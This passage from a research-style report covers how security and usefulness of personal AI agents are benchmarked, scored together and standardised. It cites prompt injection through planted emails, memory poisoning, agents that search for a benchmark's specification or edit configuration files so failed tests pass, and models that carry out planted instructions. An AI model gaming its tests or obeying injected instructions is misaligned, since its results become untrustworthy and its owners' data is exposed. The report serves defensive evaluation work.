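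Capability benchmarks also age, leak into training data and reward agents that exploit the test, so they are less stable than this contrast suggests. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues describe all three problems in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The paper covers agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, so it isn't direct evidence about whether personal agents resist attacks. But much of what it describes could happen in any fixed test.

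Some of their examples come from capability benchmarks. In BrowseComp, which has agents find obscure information online, some agents worked out that they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification. An audit found that agents could exploit every task in benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, for instance by changing configuration files so that failed tests counted as passes. Some of the agents in the audit had instructions to look for such exploits, so the audit shows what is possible in these benchmarks rather than how agents usually behave.

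A benchmark can also reward an agent for a mistake. In an invented example, an agent looking for a flaw in a program writes its own testing code, which crashes. The grader only checks for a crash, so it credits the agent with finding a flaw in the program when the flaw is in the agent's testing code. Something similar could happen on an ordinary errand if the grader checked only that a file called "lease" had appeared in the right folder.

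Researchers can keep using a test long after it stops being useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to intrusion-detection datasets that researchers kept using for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark's format, so its score might improve even if it hasn't seen any of the questions.

These examples show that an old capability score may be unreliable too, but the two kinds of test still differ. If the lease errand leaks, its designers can write new errands of the same kind, and the score will again be some evidence of how the agent handles ordinary work. New attacks of the same kind will show whether the agent memorised the old ones, but not how it would handle attacks invented by someone who had studied its defences. Some errands, such as negotiating a price, partly share this problem, because the seller may learn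 how the agent bargains and adjust.

Ageing causes a particular problem for a benchmark that measures both security and capability. Familiarity with the benchmark's errands and attacks raises the task success rate and lowers the attack success rate. An agent could therefore seem to become both more useful and more secure without improving at either.

### Keeping a fixed suite and adding new attacks

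Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. They would keep a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and add a live set that reflects recent developments. Developers of personal agents could use the stable set to check whether an update had reopened an old weakness, and the live set to see how the agent copes with attacks they haven't prepared for.

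The live set no longer has to be expensive. RedClaw-Bench is fixed, but Li and colleagues also released the software that generated it. The software pairs nine kinds of harm with twelve attack strategies, records which of the 108 pairings it has covered, then tries the neglected ones and avoids patterns it has used before. At their reported cost per attack, generating 330 new attacks would cost less than $33, not counting the time people spend checking them.

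New attacks make it harder to tell whether agents are improving, though. Suppose last year's agent fell for 10% of last year's attacks, and this year's agent falls for 15% of this year's. The new agent may still be more resistant. If last year's agent falls for 30% of this year's attacks, the new agent falls for half as many. Testers therefore need to run old agents on new attacks as well.

Anthropic follows a similar practice with other safety tests in its card for Claude Fable 5.1. It reports older models' scores alongside the new model's and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests. It also replaced its set of tests on influence operations with a broader one that it grades more strictly. A reader who compared an old score from one card with a new score from another could mistake a change in the test for a change in the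 model.

A model that generates attacks can also overlook some kinds of attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using a variety of models and settings to reduce this risk. Human attackers would help too. The organisers of the public competition want to hold it repeatedly, with new scenarios and current models each time. Anthropic has run a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

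Testers could also keep the attacks private so developers can't train on them. But then outsiders can't check whether the attacks are realistic or the grader is fair. The attacks are also hard to keep private when a company hosts the model, because every test sends an attack to the company's servers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of attacks after a few months, add the best ones to the stable set, and write new ones for the next round.

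Canaries could help detect some leaks. These are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to see or repeat. If one appears in an agent's answer, the agent has probably read the test's solutions or was trained on them. But a canary won't reveal that a developer trained the model on reworded versions of the attacks.

### Reporting the attacker's budget

Whichever attacks testers use, the attack success rate is more informative if they also report the effort and resources behind the attacks. At minimum, an owner would need to know how many attempts the attacker made against each target, what the attacker could see after each one, and whether the attacker had practised on a copy of the agent. The money and computing power used also matter, as does the skill of the person or model that wrote the attacks, since an attempt by GPT-Red is evidently more effective than one by a typical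 human tester.

Results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one. For the lease agent, testers could report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the share levelled off early, extra attempts would barely help that attacker. If it kept rising, the owner might want to limit how many messages from strangers the agent reads.

Testers should count each scenario once when they calculate these shares, however many attempts succeed, and report the worst scenarios as well as the average. They should also state the number of scenarios, because with only 14, success in one more adds about seven percentage points.

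Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a dollar budget for testing a related problem, whether an agent can cheat on a benchmark. If an agent trying to cheat can't compromise the test environment for $10,000, for example, testers could treat the environment as secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. Security tests for personal agents could also use a budget, based on what the attacker stands to gain. Most attackers wouldn't find it worth spending $500 to get one person's lease, but they could justify spending it on an attack that works against thousands of bank accounts. The budget would need regular updating, because cheaper and better models let an attacker do more with the same money.

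Giving attackers the same number of attempts also doesn't make two benchmarks equivalent. Ten attempts in a browser may be easier or harder to resist than ten by email, even with the same attacker. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers have to change one at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models. For personal agents, researchers could hold the model, harness and errand constant while giving the attacker more attempts, then hold the number of attempts constant while changing the harness.

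## Can usefulness and security be put on one scale?

Usefulness and security can be put on one scale, but only after someone decides how many completed tasks offset one successful attack. A benchmark can't supply that number, and agents' owners have good reasons to choose different ones. The choice affects how two agents rank only when the more useful one is also easier to attack, because an agent that is both more useful and more secure ranks higher on any sensible scale.

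### What is a breach worth?

RedClaw-Bench is a good example because Li and colleagues measured task success and attack success on the same cases. The table gives both rates for three harnesses, averaged over four models, on the 150 poisoning cases, in which the attacker tries to plant something harmful in the agent's persistent state. The score is task success minus w times attack success, where w is the weight on a breach.

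| Harness | Task success | Attack success | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | 80.2% | 64.2% | 73.8 | 16.0 | −48.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 72.2% | 26.3% | 69.6 | 45.9 | 19.6 |
| SeClaw | 52.8% | 13.0% | 51.5 | 39.8 | 26.8 |

Each harness comes first at one of the three weights. To find where the lead changes from Nanobot to ZeroClaw, we set their scores equal:

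80.2 − 64.2w = 72.2 − 26.3w

w = 8.0 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 0.21

The same calculation for ZeroClaw and SeClaw gives 19.4 ÷ 13.3, or about 1.46. Nanobot therefore leads if a breach cancels out less than about a fifth of a completed task, ZeroClaw leads if it cancels out between about a fifth and about one and a half tasks, and SeClaw leads if it cancels out more.

These figures average over four models, but an owner will usually run one. The ranges look quite different for each:

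| Model | Nanobot leads | ZeroClaw leads | SeClaw leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | w below 0.52 | 0.52 to 9.0 | above 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | never | below 1.99 | above 1.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | w below 0.14 | above 0.14 | never |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | w below 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.49 | above 0.49 |

An owner with a weight of 1 should choose SeClaw for DeepSeek V4 Pro and ZeroClaw for the other three models. ZeroClaw protects DeepSeek poorly, with an attack success rate of 63.3%, compared with 11% to 19% for the other models. Some of the boundaries are fragile. The 9.0 boundary for GPT-5.4 depends on a difference of two percentage points in attack success rate, or three cases out of 150.

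The weight, w, also has to fit the test. RedClaw-Bench's trigger cases begin with the poison already in place, and a breach in them does actual harm, so an owner has no reason to keep a weight of 1. Keeping it would mean switching from ZeroClaw to SeClaw, because ZeroClaw leads on average in these cases only when w is between 0.39 and 0.43.

### Other ways to choose

There are at least four alternatives to a weighted score, each based on different assumptions about how bad a breach is and how often attacks happen.

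| Rule | Severity of a breach | Frequency of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Every breach costs w tasks | Hidden in w |
| Minimum security, then usefulness | Intolerable above the limit, free below it | Hidden in the limit |
| Frontier | No assumption | No assumption |
| Correct and safe runs only | Cancels the task it happened in | The same as in the test |
| Expected cost | A stated loss | A stated share of errands |

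A minimum security level rules out agents that are too easy to attack, and the owner then picks the most useful of the rest. If the limit on attack success in the poisoning cases is 20%, the owner picks SeClaw. At a limit of 30% the pick is ZeroClaw, and at 60% it is NemoClaw, which has 74.0% task success and 56.2% attack success. At 5%, none of the harnesses qualifies. That may be the most useful result, and a weighted score can't show it because some agent always ranks first.

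A 30% limit passes agents at 1% and 29% alike but fails one at 31%. ZeroClaw's 26.3% comes from 600 runs. Even if those runs were independent, its true rate on similar cases could be anywhere from about 23% to 30%, so whether it met a 25% limit would depend partly on chance. A limit set for one benchmark also can't be applied unchanged to another. RedClaw-Bench kept only attacks that had worked on OpenClaw, so 20% is a much stricter limit there than on AgentDojo.

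A frontier lists every agent that no other agent matches or beats on both measures. Of the five harnesses that ran with at least three models, only OpenClaw is excluded, because Nanobot scores higher on both. Nanobot leads by less than two points on each measure, so even this exclusion could be due to chance. A frontier requires no value judgements, but it leaves the owner with four harnesses to choose from.

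The frontier does keep some options that a weighted score would hide. NemoClaw is on the frontier, but no weight puts it first, because it beats Nanobot only when w is above 0.78 and ZeroClaw only when w is below 0.06. NemoClaw's averages leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it couldn't run, but the result is the same if we compare all the harnesses on the other three models. An owner with a firm limit of 60% would still want to know about NemoClaw.

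**Counting only runs that are both correct and safe** gives a single, easy-to-understand number. Li and colleagues report the two rates separately, not how often both conditions held, but we can calculate limits for each model and average them. ZeroClaw was correct and safe in between 46% and 62% of runs, SeClaw in between 40% and 53%, and Nanobot in between 16% and 36%. The low figures assume that successful attacks happened in runs that also finished the task, and the high figures assume that they happened in failed runs as far as possible. ZeroClaw beats Nanobot by this rule, but it may or may not beat SeClaw.

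Under this rule, a breach can lower the agent's score by at most the value of one task. If an agent fails to file the lease and also sends it to a stranger, it gets zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. The rule also scores the agent as if every errand came with an attack, as in the test.

**Expected cost** makes both assumptions explicit. Let v be the value of a completed errand, a the share of errands that meet an attack, and L the loss when an attack succeeds. Then:

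expected value per errand = v × task success − a × L × attack success

This is the same weighted score, with w equal to aL ÷ v. Suppose a completed errand is worth $2 and one errand in 1,000 is attacked. Nanobot is the best choice if a breach costs less than about $420, ZeroClaw if it costs between about $420 and $2,900, and SeClaw if it costs more. If one errand in 10,000 is attacked, both boundaries are ten times as high.

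The hard part is finding a and L. Benchmarks don't measure how often attacks occur. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on the public red-teaming competition with 13 models and warn against reading its success rates as real-world attack frequencies. Competitors could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real outsider usually can't do.

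The RedClaw-Bench rates also need adjusting before they go into the formula. Every case contains an attack, so the task success rate may be wrong for the 999 in 1,000 errands that have none. A poisoned file causes a loss only if it later leads to harm. Using an average loss also treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 the same as a certain loss of $500, though few owners would see them as equal.

### Do usefulness and security rise together?

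The choice of weight would matter much less if agents' usefulness and security were strongly enough correlated, because every weight would give nearly the same ranking. A separate security score would then be redundant for ranking agents, but it would still be needed to show whether the best agent was secure enough. If the correlation is low, a merged score is misleading because it can give the same number to agents with very different security.

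In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. They treated anything below 0.4 as low.

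About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues worry that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Results for security benchmarks were mixed. Older tests built from fixed collections of misleading text had correlations with capability of 0.46 to 0.82. For three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. These were chat models without tools, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

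More recent evidence comes from the competition and two other 2026 papers. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and command output that agents read while doing 40 technical tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025 on several safety tests. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models were more secure or safer.

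| Study | Measure of capability | Measure of security or safety | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Science questions | Resisting indirect injection | 13 | 0.31 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Knowledge and reasoning questions | Resisting indirect injection | 16 | 0.28 |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Knowledge and science questions | Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
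| Wang, Han and colleagues | Knowledge and science questions | Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | 21 | −0.44 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and with 13 models it could easily be due to chance. The −0.44 correlation is also unstable, since it shrank to −0.16 when Wang, Han and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models.

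Task success measures usefulness more directly than exam questions do, but it doesn't predict security any better. The figures Nguyen and colleagues published for 18 models give a correlation of about −0.07 between task success without attacks and resistance to attacks. GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each completed 92.5% of tasks without attacks, but attacks on them succeeded 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9% of the time, respectively. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a normal step and carried it out along with the user's request. It still completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack, so a score based on task success alone would not have revealed the problem.

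Papers disagree about whether more useful models are less secure. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models producing better work were more likely to carry out harmful actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzed an earlier red-teaming competition, found little or no consistent relationship. The type of attack may explain some of the disagreement. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), larger models resisted obvious attacks better but were more vulnerable to attacks that looked like ordinary user instructions.

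Small samples may explain some of it too. Wang, Han and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. The trade-off disappeared when they tested 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Their results also raise a problem for a single security score, even before adding usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the second worst at resisting planted instructions on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the small model's high score may come from incompetence.

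Ordinary mistakes may be more closely related to capability than successful attacks are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without any attacker and found that recent leading models broke far fewer rules in customer-service tasks. But ClawsBench found no consistent relationship between task success and unsafe actions. Coping with harmless disruptions isn't closely related to capability either. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), two DeepSeek models were one point apart on a general capability index, but one lost more than ten times as much of its score as the other when the researchers disturbed their working conditions.

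Harnesses show a different pattern from models. Across the five RedClaw-Bench harnesses that ran with at least three models, the correlation between task success and resistance to poisoning is about −0.88. Five harnesses is a very small sample, but a trade-off is plausible because a harness can gain security by blocking actions that some errands need. The weight given to a breach may therefore matter most to owners who have already picked a model and are choosing a harness.

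A defence doesn't always trade usefulness for security. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about planted instructions to the prompts of five models, using tasks on which attacks had worked especially well. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task success rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the warnings were worth adding however the owner weighs usefulness against security. Task success fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, so the owner would have to decide whether the extra security was worth the lost usefulness.

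### What do existing indices do?

Some well-known composite scores leave security out. Version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models, weighted its component tests equally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) lists their subjects as reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions, long documents and agentic work. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index.

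Rabanser and colleagues measure safety but deliberately keep it out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness to faults and rewording. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Averaging this score with others would hide the danger further, so the researchers treat safety as a hard constraint. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels for consistency and safety before deploying an agent, with higher levels for agents that act without human review.

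Several benchmarks for OpenClaw-style agents do put safety into the score, but as a gate rather than a weighted part. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score each attempt as:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action and 1 otherwise, and α and β add up to 1. Robustness here means recovering from tool errors, not resisting attacks. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses the same kind of gate, with weights of 0.80 for completion and 0.20 for robustness. In *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a prohibited word in the output also reduces the whole score to zero.

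The gate stops an agent from making up for a violation within a task, but good scores on other tasks can still offset it because the benchmark averages the scores. Only 86 of Claw-Eval's 300 tasks contain a forbidden action, so an agent that broke a rule in all 86 and did everything else perfectly would still average 71%. The gate also works only if the grader notices the violation, and Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary AI judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their full method caught.

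*AgentStripes* (2026) applies gates to the overall result. It rates an agent on 40 capabilities, drawn partly from AgentDojo and from security guidance by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Each capability has a fixed severity of high, medium or low. Nine are gate capabilities, and a weakness in any of them can keep the agent below the level its total score would earn. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness index with an admissibility gate and rules that block an agent outright.

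An overall gate works like the minimum security level described above and has the same weakness. Whoever designs the index sets one limit for all owners, regardless of how much each has at stake.

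## Who is writing common rules for testing agents?

Engineers at China Mobile, the industry consortium MLCommons, the US standards agency NIST and several governments' AI institutes are working on common rules for testing agents. So far they have produced drafts, guidelines and joint experiments, none of which binds developers. Most of this work covers security or privacy but not whether the agent does its job.

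### A draft with 55 security measures

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Its four authors, who work for the telecoms company China Mobile, submitted it in July to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It applies to many kinds of agent, including personal agents with long-term memory, and sorts its 55 measures into four dimensions.

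| Dimension | Measures | Example of what a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | 10 | Whether the model forgets a safety rule buried in a very long text |
| Interaction security | 14 | Whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page |
| Operational security | 9 | Whether a stop command really ends everything the agent was running |
| Basic security | 22 | Whether a memory poisoned in one session causes harm in the next |

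The memory measure tracks an attack across sessions, which few benchmarks do. Other measures cover logs, expiring permissions and the deletion of personal data, areas similar to the gaps that *Clawed and Dangerous* found in ten security benchmarks.

Every measure is a pass rate, the share of test cases passed. A case fails if the agent doesn't respond in time, so an agent can't look safe by stalling, but it could still look safe by promptly refusing because none of the 55 measures covers whether it completed an ordinary task.

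Han and colleagues describe five test methods:

- static tests of the model;
- batches of hostile input sent through each of the agent's entry points;
- simulations of long jobs, with contaminated material added along the way;
- audits of the agent's tool calls, permissions and code in an isolated environment;
- exercises in which attackers keep generating new attacks, followed by a rating.

The last method allows for adaptive attacks, but the draft sets no budget for the attacker. The draft also has no ready-made test cases and no connector like CUBE's, so two laboratories could follow it and still run very different tests.

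The final score is a weighted average of the four dimension scores, each of which is a weighted average of its measures. An agent with 80 points or more is low risk, one with 60 to 80 is medium risk, and anything lower is high risk and has to go offline at once. Testers may adjust the weights to suit the type of agent and its use. This makes sense for a single buyer, but two scores are comparable only if their weights match.

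An average can also hide a serious weakness. With equal weights throughout, an agent that failed every test of indirect prompt injection and passed everything else would score about 98. Under the draft, a low-risk agent has no medium-risk or high-risk defects, but there is no rule for an agent with both a high score and a serious defect.

### What happened when the authors tried it

Han and colleagues tested OpenClaw and another agent platform, Hermes. OpenClaw scored 15.5 and Hermes 57.3, so both were high risk. The 42-point gap is little help to an owner choosing between them.

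OpenClaw was tested on 16 measures and Hermes on 38, with only 12 in common. On the five shared interaction measures, OpenClaw averaged 26.7 and Hermes zero. OpenClaw partly passed the indirect prompt injection test, which Hermes failed completely. An owner who mainly worried about a planted email in the lease errand might therefore choose OpenClaw, despite its much lower total.

Measures with the same name weren't always the same test either. For "hallucination mitigation", OpenClaw had to notice that a file it was supposed to download didn't match its description, while Hermes was given disguised hostile instructions. For "privacy leakage prevention", the testers searched OpenClaw's network traffic for a secret, but with Hermes they checked whether one user could access another's data.

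OpenClaw was tested with two models, a commercial version of Qwen and a smaller one running on the testers' own computer. The commercial model detected the problem in both model-native tests and the local one didn't, but the draft records a single score of zero for each test. That would mislead someone using the commercial model.

The draft also gives OpenClaw a model-native score of 25, although those two zeros should make it zero. Correcting this would lower the total from 15.5 to about 9.8. The slides that accompany the draft, Chen's *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, put the total at 9.09 and list four weights that add up to 102%. OpenClaw is high risk on any of these figures, but the discrepancies could change the risk rating of an agent near a boundary.

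### Is the draft a standard?

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and publication doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it. This one is an individual draft, so it belongs to its authors until a working group adopts it. Its intended status is only "Informational", so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF eventually published it.

The authors sent the draft to the working group on benchmarking methodology, which mostly deals with network equipment. The IETF (2026) lists it among the last items of a session at its July meeting in Vienna. Another session at the meeting covered feedback on a proposed joint charter for the benchmarking group and another measurement group, so it may be unclear which group would handle the draft. There is no sign that either group has adopted it or that the authors have revised it. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless they revise it.

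### MLCommons and privacy

MLCommons, best known for its MLPerf speed tests of AI hardware and software, published the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy on 1 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). The taxonomy lists 25 ways agents can mishandle personal information, grouped into five domains, and gives a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. MLCommons is inviting comments and aims to turn the taxonomy into benchmarks in 2027.

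The taxonomy would give testers a common threat model for privacy, including leaks that happen without an attacker. MLCommons is concerned that an agent can leak data through its tools even when its replies look harmless. In the lease errand, the owner might see a correct message that the document is in its folder, but not see that the agent also sent the landlord's bank details to an outside service.

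The chain of stages could also help benchmarks separate poisoned memory from the harm it later causes.

The taxonomy doesn't measure usefulness, but the benchmarks may need to. MLCommons wants agents to use only the data they need to do what the user intended. An agent that does nothing could score well on that unless the benchmarks also report task success.

In 2025, MLCommons co-hosted a meeting of 34 organisations and asked what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent in 2026 that could place orders or issue refunds (MLCommons, 2025). Meta's Muse has since reached millions of people and makes purchases for them, while the privacy benchmarks are at least a few weeks away and possibly a year.

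### Government institutes

The main US body writing these rules is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ANSI, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems*, 2026). By October 2026 its documents used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026).

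In January, the centre asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research. The research includes security evaluations meant partly for "consumer comparison", which is close to what someone choosing a personal agent needs.

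On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Benchmark designers who used these categories could more easily state a common threat model, but the taxonomy isn't itself a test.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls and that nobody instructed it to take. Actions that an attacker directed don't count, so if an agent sent the lease to a stranger because it followed instructions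 in a planted email, that would add to an attack success rate but not to a count of control incidents. A company could therefore report no control incidents and still have an agent that is easy to hijack.

NIST also works on capability, but separately from its work on security. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a service launched in July that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from 24 November, deals with uplift, the difference AI makes to what people can do.

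Government institutes also run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Singapore and Korea institutes report that agents had difficulty handling sensitive data in the network's last joint test of agents, even when nobody was attacking (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). That result led the two institutes to run their own joint test of data leaks, which graded both correctness and safety. These exercises help institutes learn how to run the same test in different places, but they don't set a pass mark for products.

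The UK institute's public collection of tests includes *AgentThreatBench*, which scores usefulness and security separately, so its results distinguish an overly cautious agent from one that fails at both. Its three tasks, two about hijacking an agent's goals and one about poisoning its memory, cover only two of the ten risks on OWASP's list for agents.

| Work | Main sense of "unify" | Does it cover usefulness? | Status |
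|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Single score | No | Individual draft |
| MLCommons taxonomy | Common threat model, for privacy | No | First draft, benchmarks planned for 2027 |
| NIST agent initiative | Common standards and protocols | Security evaluations only | Voluntary |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Common threat model | No | Draft, open for comment |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Common reporting rules, for incidents | No | Voluntary |
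| Singapore–Korea test | Common tasks | Yes | Completed experiment |
| *AgentThreatBench* | Common tasks | Yes | Public benchmark |

### Should there be common rules yet?

The best argument for common rules is that buyers can't compare claims without them. If two companies say their agents resist prompt injection, a buyer first needs to know whether each means the model alone or the whole product. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a workshop report, recommends a common reference architecture for agents, partly to give researchers a shared vocabulary and make evaluation more methodical.

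Common rules would also help buyers who can negotiate their contracts. A standards profile from the University of California, Berkeley, calls on businesses to put safeguards for agents in their purchasing contracts, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*. Such a clause is easier to enforce if it refers to a test that both sides accept. The owner of a personal agent can't negotiate a contract with Meta, but might benefit if large customers could.

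A fixed list of measures also makes selective reporting easier to spot. Readers can see that Han and colleagues left out 39 of their 55 measures when they tested OpenClaw. If a company chose its own measures, readers might never learn which ones it had dropped.

Companies' own tests seem to miss a lot. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites VentureBeat surveys of businesses that test AI before release. Between 42% and 52% of these businesses had released an agent or other language-model feature in the past year that passed their tests and then failed in use. But the surveys don't show that common rules would have caught these failures, and Kota warns that a product can satisfy a complete privacy checklist and still violate privacy.

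Products change faster than standards, which is one reason to wait. The OpenClaw version in the July draft was 2026.2.9, apparently from February. Attacks change too, and Abdelnabi and colleagues count staleness among the main weaknesses of security benchmarks. The draft names some existing attack tools and a public collection of jailbreak templates. If a standard required these, developers could prepare for them.

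The sponsors may also have an interest in the result. Hermes, the higher-scoring agent in the China Mobile trial, ran partly on a model from China Mobile's own Jiutian family. At MLCommons, one of the two people profiled on the privacy group's web page is Google's data protection officer, and the taxonomy lists 19 authors without their affiliations. NIST's agent initiative aims at "cementing U.S. dominance" as well as security. These interests are a reason to have outsiders run the tests and to publish who paid for them. They don't prove bias, and people who build agents often know most about how agents fail.

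These objections apply mostly to rules that fix the attacks, the weights or the pass mark, and much less to rules about disclosure. A requirement to name the version tested, for example, doesn't go out of date when someone releases a new version, and it makes a sponsor's choices easier to see.

### The minimum to disclose

No single document here has a complete list, but together they supply most of what a reader needs to compare two results.

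| What to disclose | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent: model, harness, versions, skills and permissions | Han and colleagues ask for the evaluation target and warn against applying one version's score to a whole product line |
| The environment: what could reach the agent, and which of its actions and outputs the testers checked | Han and colleagues ask for the environment, its boundaries and any constraints |
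| The attacker: goals, access, knowledge and number of attempts | The first three follow NIST's attack taxonomy, and attempts are part of an attacker's capabilities |
| The source of any harm: an attacker, the owner or the agent's own mistake | NIST, NSA and CISA separate uninstructed actions from instructed ones |
| The count: cases, passes, timeouts, omitted measures and any weights | The scoring rules from Han and colleagues, and the problems in their trial |
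| The grader: a program, an AI model or a person, and how often they disagreed | SG AISI and KR AISI warn that automated and human evaluations can be inconsistent |
| Task success beside the security result | *AgentThreatBench* reports both |

A reader comparing two agents directly would want their reports to match on everything except the agent. If the attackers also differ, the reader can at least see that the agent may not explain a gap in the scores.

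Han and colleagues advise caution about publishing complete test data. Details such as an agent's memory capacity could help an attacker overload it, and newly discovered attacks could spread before developers fix the weaknesses they exploit. But testers can disclose everything in the table without releasing the attacks.

The main weakness of the China Mobile trial is that the draft doesn't say how many test cases are behind its scores. Every score was 0, 66.7 or 100. A 66.7 might mean that the agent passed two of three cases, or that a tester chose "partially pass" on a three-grade scale.
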